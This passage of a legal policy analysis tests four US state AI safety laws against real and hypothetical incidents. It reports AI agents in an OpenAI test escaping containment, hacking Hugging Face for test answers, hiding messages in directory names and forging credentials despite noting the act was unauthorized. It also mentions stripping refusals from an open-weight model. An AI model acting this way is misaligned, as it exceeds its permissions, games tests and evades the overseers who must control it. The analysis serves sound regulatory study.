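SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to report the campaign, because nobody was hurt and Claude did not deceive Anthropic. The hackers had deceived Claude by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. SB 1047 arguably would have required a report within 72 hours, because it covered a critical failure of a developer's controls that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Anthropic needed ten days to map the campaign, so that report would have been incomplete. Anthropic told the authorities anyway and published its account in November. SB 3444's shield would not have applied, so the victims could have sued Anthropic for negligence.

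### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents, running mainly on an unreleased model, escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. No person directed them. METR put the number of agents at 1,200, according to KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026). According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to such tests.

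OpenAI never released the main model, but that doesn't matter under SB 53, which covers developing and using a model as well as deploying it. The attack also fits two of the routes listed in the law, as a cyberattack without human oversight and as an escape from the developer's control.

Under SB 1047 and SB 3444, a court would have to judge the model's state of mind. It would have some evidence, because OpenAI published parts of the agents' written reasoning. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and the attack continued. Contribution isn't in doubt, so the attack falls outside the bills only because it did too little damage. Five datasets and some stolen passwords amount to far less than the thresholds of $500 million and $1 billion.

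#### Did OpenAI have to report it?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes this a closer question than state officials suggested. Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, is a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Catastrophic harm counts once it has happened. The only other category is a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

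Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI says it is far from clear whether the California, New York or Illinois law required a report.

There is a good argument that the deception category applied. The agents encoded messages to one another in directory names and forged administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had designed the test to find out whether models could exploit software, not whether they would deceive it. The company called the incident a "warning shot". It could reply that bypassing a control isn't deception. That is fair for much of what the agents did, but it is a weak answer to the forged credentials. Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their full reports.

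If the category did apply, OpenAI had until 4 August to report under SB 53, 15 days after it traced the attack to its own agents. The 72 hours allowed by New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* would have ended on 23 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before either deadline. But the RAISE Act's 72 hours start when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and in late May one OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. A regulator could argue that the RAISE Act deadline passed before the attack on Hugging Face began. The evidence about May comes from OpenAI, because it asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

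SB 1047 would have settled the question by requiring developers to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if that behavior raised the risk of a critical harm.

#### Other consequences

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to deal with models that get around oversight during internal use. If OpenAI broke a promise in its framework, California could fine it. Officials might also have learned about the problem from OpenAI's regular confidential summaries of internal risks, though possibly months later.

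SB 1047's ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk exempted "reasonable evaluation". The attorney general could have argued that a test with such weak containment wasn't reasonable. OpenAI could also have faced a fine if it breached its duty of care and data was stolen as a result.

Illinois's SB 3444 would not have protected OpenAI, because the harm was too small. If the agents had done $2 billion of damage, OpenAI's protection would have been uncertain. The bill requires a transparency report when a model is released, and the main model had not been released. OpenAI would have had to argue that it was excused from this requirement because it did not reasonably foresee a material difference between the main model and one it had already evaluated.

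California sued OpenAI in November 2026 for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither claim requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, the total would be $400,000. The state is also seeking an order requiring better safeguards, which would probably matter much more to OpenAI. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

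### A ransomware attack on hospitals

Suppose a gang uses a hosted frontier model to plan a ransomware attack on California hospitals. The model suggests targets and writes detailed instructions, while the gang carries out every step and corrects the plan as it goes. The attack costs $1.5 billion. Of that, $1.1 billion comes from destroyed records, ruined software and ransom payments, and the rest from lost income. No patients are injured.

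The damage meets SB 53's monetary threshold even if lost income is excluded. But people supervised the attack throughout, so it probably isn't a catastrophe under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Classifying it as extortion wouldn't change that, because extortion by a model also counts only if people didn't supervise it. The developer wouldn't have to report the attack. California could fine the developer only if the developer had broken another duty, such as a promise in its framework to block help with ransomware.

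If the gang had instead given the model a list of hospitals and left it to run the attack alone, the same loss would probably count under SB 53. GTG-1002 falls between the two versions because a model did most of the work and people approved the main steps.

SB 1047 would probably have covered the first version, although general advice about which hospital to attack first might not have counted as the precise instructions the bill required. The developer would have had 72 hours to report the attack after learning of it. If the developer had skipped its safety tests and that had led to the attack, the attorney general could have sought damages as well as a fine.

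Under SB 3444 the developer would want the attack to count as a critical harm, so it would argue that the gang's involvement was not human intervention. If a judge agreed, and the developer had met the bill's other conditions, the hospitals could not recover anything from it for negligence. Otherwise they could sue for the full $1.5 billion.

They would still have to prove that the model made a difference. Ransomware gangs attacked hospitals long before they had AI, so the developer would argue that this gang could have carried out the attack without the model. New York's act expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

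### A chemical attack using a modified open-weight model

Suppose an attacker downloads an open-weight model, removes its refusals and uses its advice in a chemical attack that seriously injures 80 people. The developer earns $50 million a year and trained the model with 7 × 10^24 operations, which would cost about $10 million at $2 per processor-hour.

The developer is outside all four laws, even though the attack is the kind of harm that SB 53 describes, with a listed weapon and more than 50 serious injuries. SB 1047's "mass casualties" would probably include it too, while SB 3444's threshold is 100 people. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models, but this developer has no frontier model. A doctor who treated the victims could use the state's public reporting channel, although the attack wouldn't meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

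If the developer had used 2 × 10^26 operations instead, it would have to report the attack within 15 days of discovering it, provided the model had materially contributed to it and given expert-level help. But with revenue of only $50 million, the developer would face no fine under SB 53 for failing to report it.

Proof would also be difficult, since the developer has no logs. Much would depend on what the attacker changed. If he only removed the refusals, the model's knowledge of chemistry came from the developer's training. If he trained it on chemistry texts he collected himself, the developer contributed less.

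The developer falls outside SB 3444's scope, so the bill's liability shield doesn't protect it and the victims could sue for negligence. At $5 million each, their claims would total $400 million, or eight years of the developer's revenue.

### The results compared

| Case | Law | Developer covered | Harm large enough | Harm of a listed kind | Contribution | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
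| GTG-1002 | SB 1047 | Yes | Not shown | Probably | Yes | Arguably a report within 72 hours |
| GTG-1002 | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Yes | Not shown | Probably not | Yes | No report |
| GTG-1002 | SB 3444 | Yes | Not shown | Probably not | Yes | No shield |
| Hugging Face | SB 1047 | Yes | No | Probably | Yes | Report within 72 hours; possible fine |
| Hugging Face | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Duty to report disputed |
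| Hugging Face | SB 3444 | Yes | No | Probably | Yes | No shield |
| Hospital ransomware | SB 1047 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the instructions were precise | Needs proof | Report within 72 hours; fine and damages if the developer broke a duty |
| Hospital ransomware | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Needs proof | No report |
| Hospital ransomware | SB 3444 | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Needs proof | Shield, if the attack counts |
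| Chemical attack | SB 1047 | No | Probably | Yes | Hard to prove | Nothing |
| Chemical attack | SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | Yes | Yes, if the help was expert-level | Hard to prove | No report |
| Chemical attack | SB 3444 | No | No | Yes | Hard to prove | No shield |

Scope excludes only the chemical attack. SB 53's harm definition excludes the other three. The attack on Hugging Face did too little damage, people supervised the ransomware attack, and both reasons probably apply to GTG-1002.

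Halving SB 53's harm thresholds, to 25 people and $500 million, would not change any of the four results, as far as anyone knows. Removing the human-oversight condition would cover the ransomware case, but not GTG-1002 unless someone showed large losses. A compute threshold of 10^24 would cover the developer in the chemical case but would not change the other three results. A legislator who wanted SB 53 to cover all four cases would have to change the scope test, the size test and the list of harms.

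Proof is hardest in the hypothetical cases. In the real ones, Anthropic and OpenAI had records of what their models did and chose to publish much of it. The size of the loss is still missing for GTG-1002. Companies seldom disclose the value of secrets stolen from them, so a law with a monetary threshold may miss very costly espionage.

SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control that injures one person. But if the model destroyed $900 million of data and hurt nobody, the developer would have to report it only if the deception category applied. This difference was partly deliberate. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's list of changes that narrowed the bill includes limiting some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm.

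Adding property damage would be simple. SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident separately, and its definition includes unauthorized access to a model's weights that damages property. New York may not need another law, because the office that runs the RAISE Act can consider further reporting requirements when it writes its rules. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power, so the Legislature would have to make the change. OpenAI has asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.
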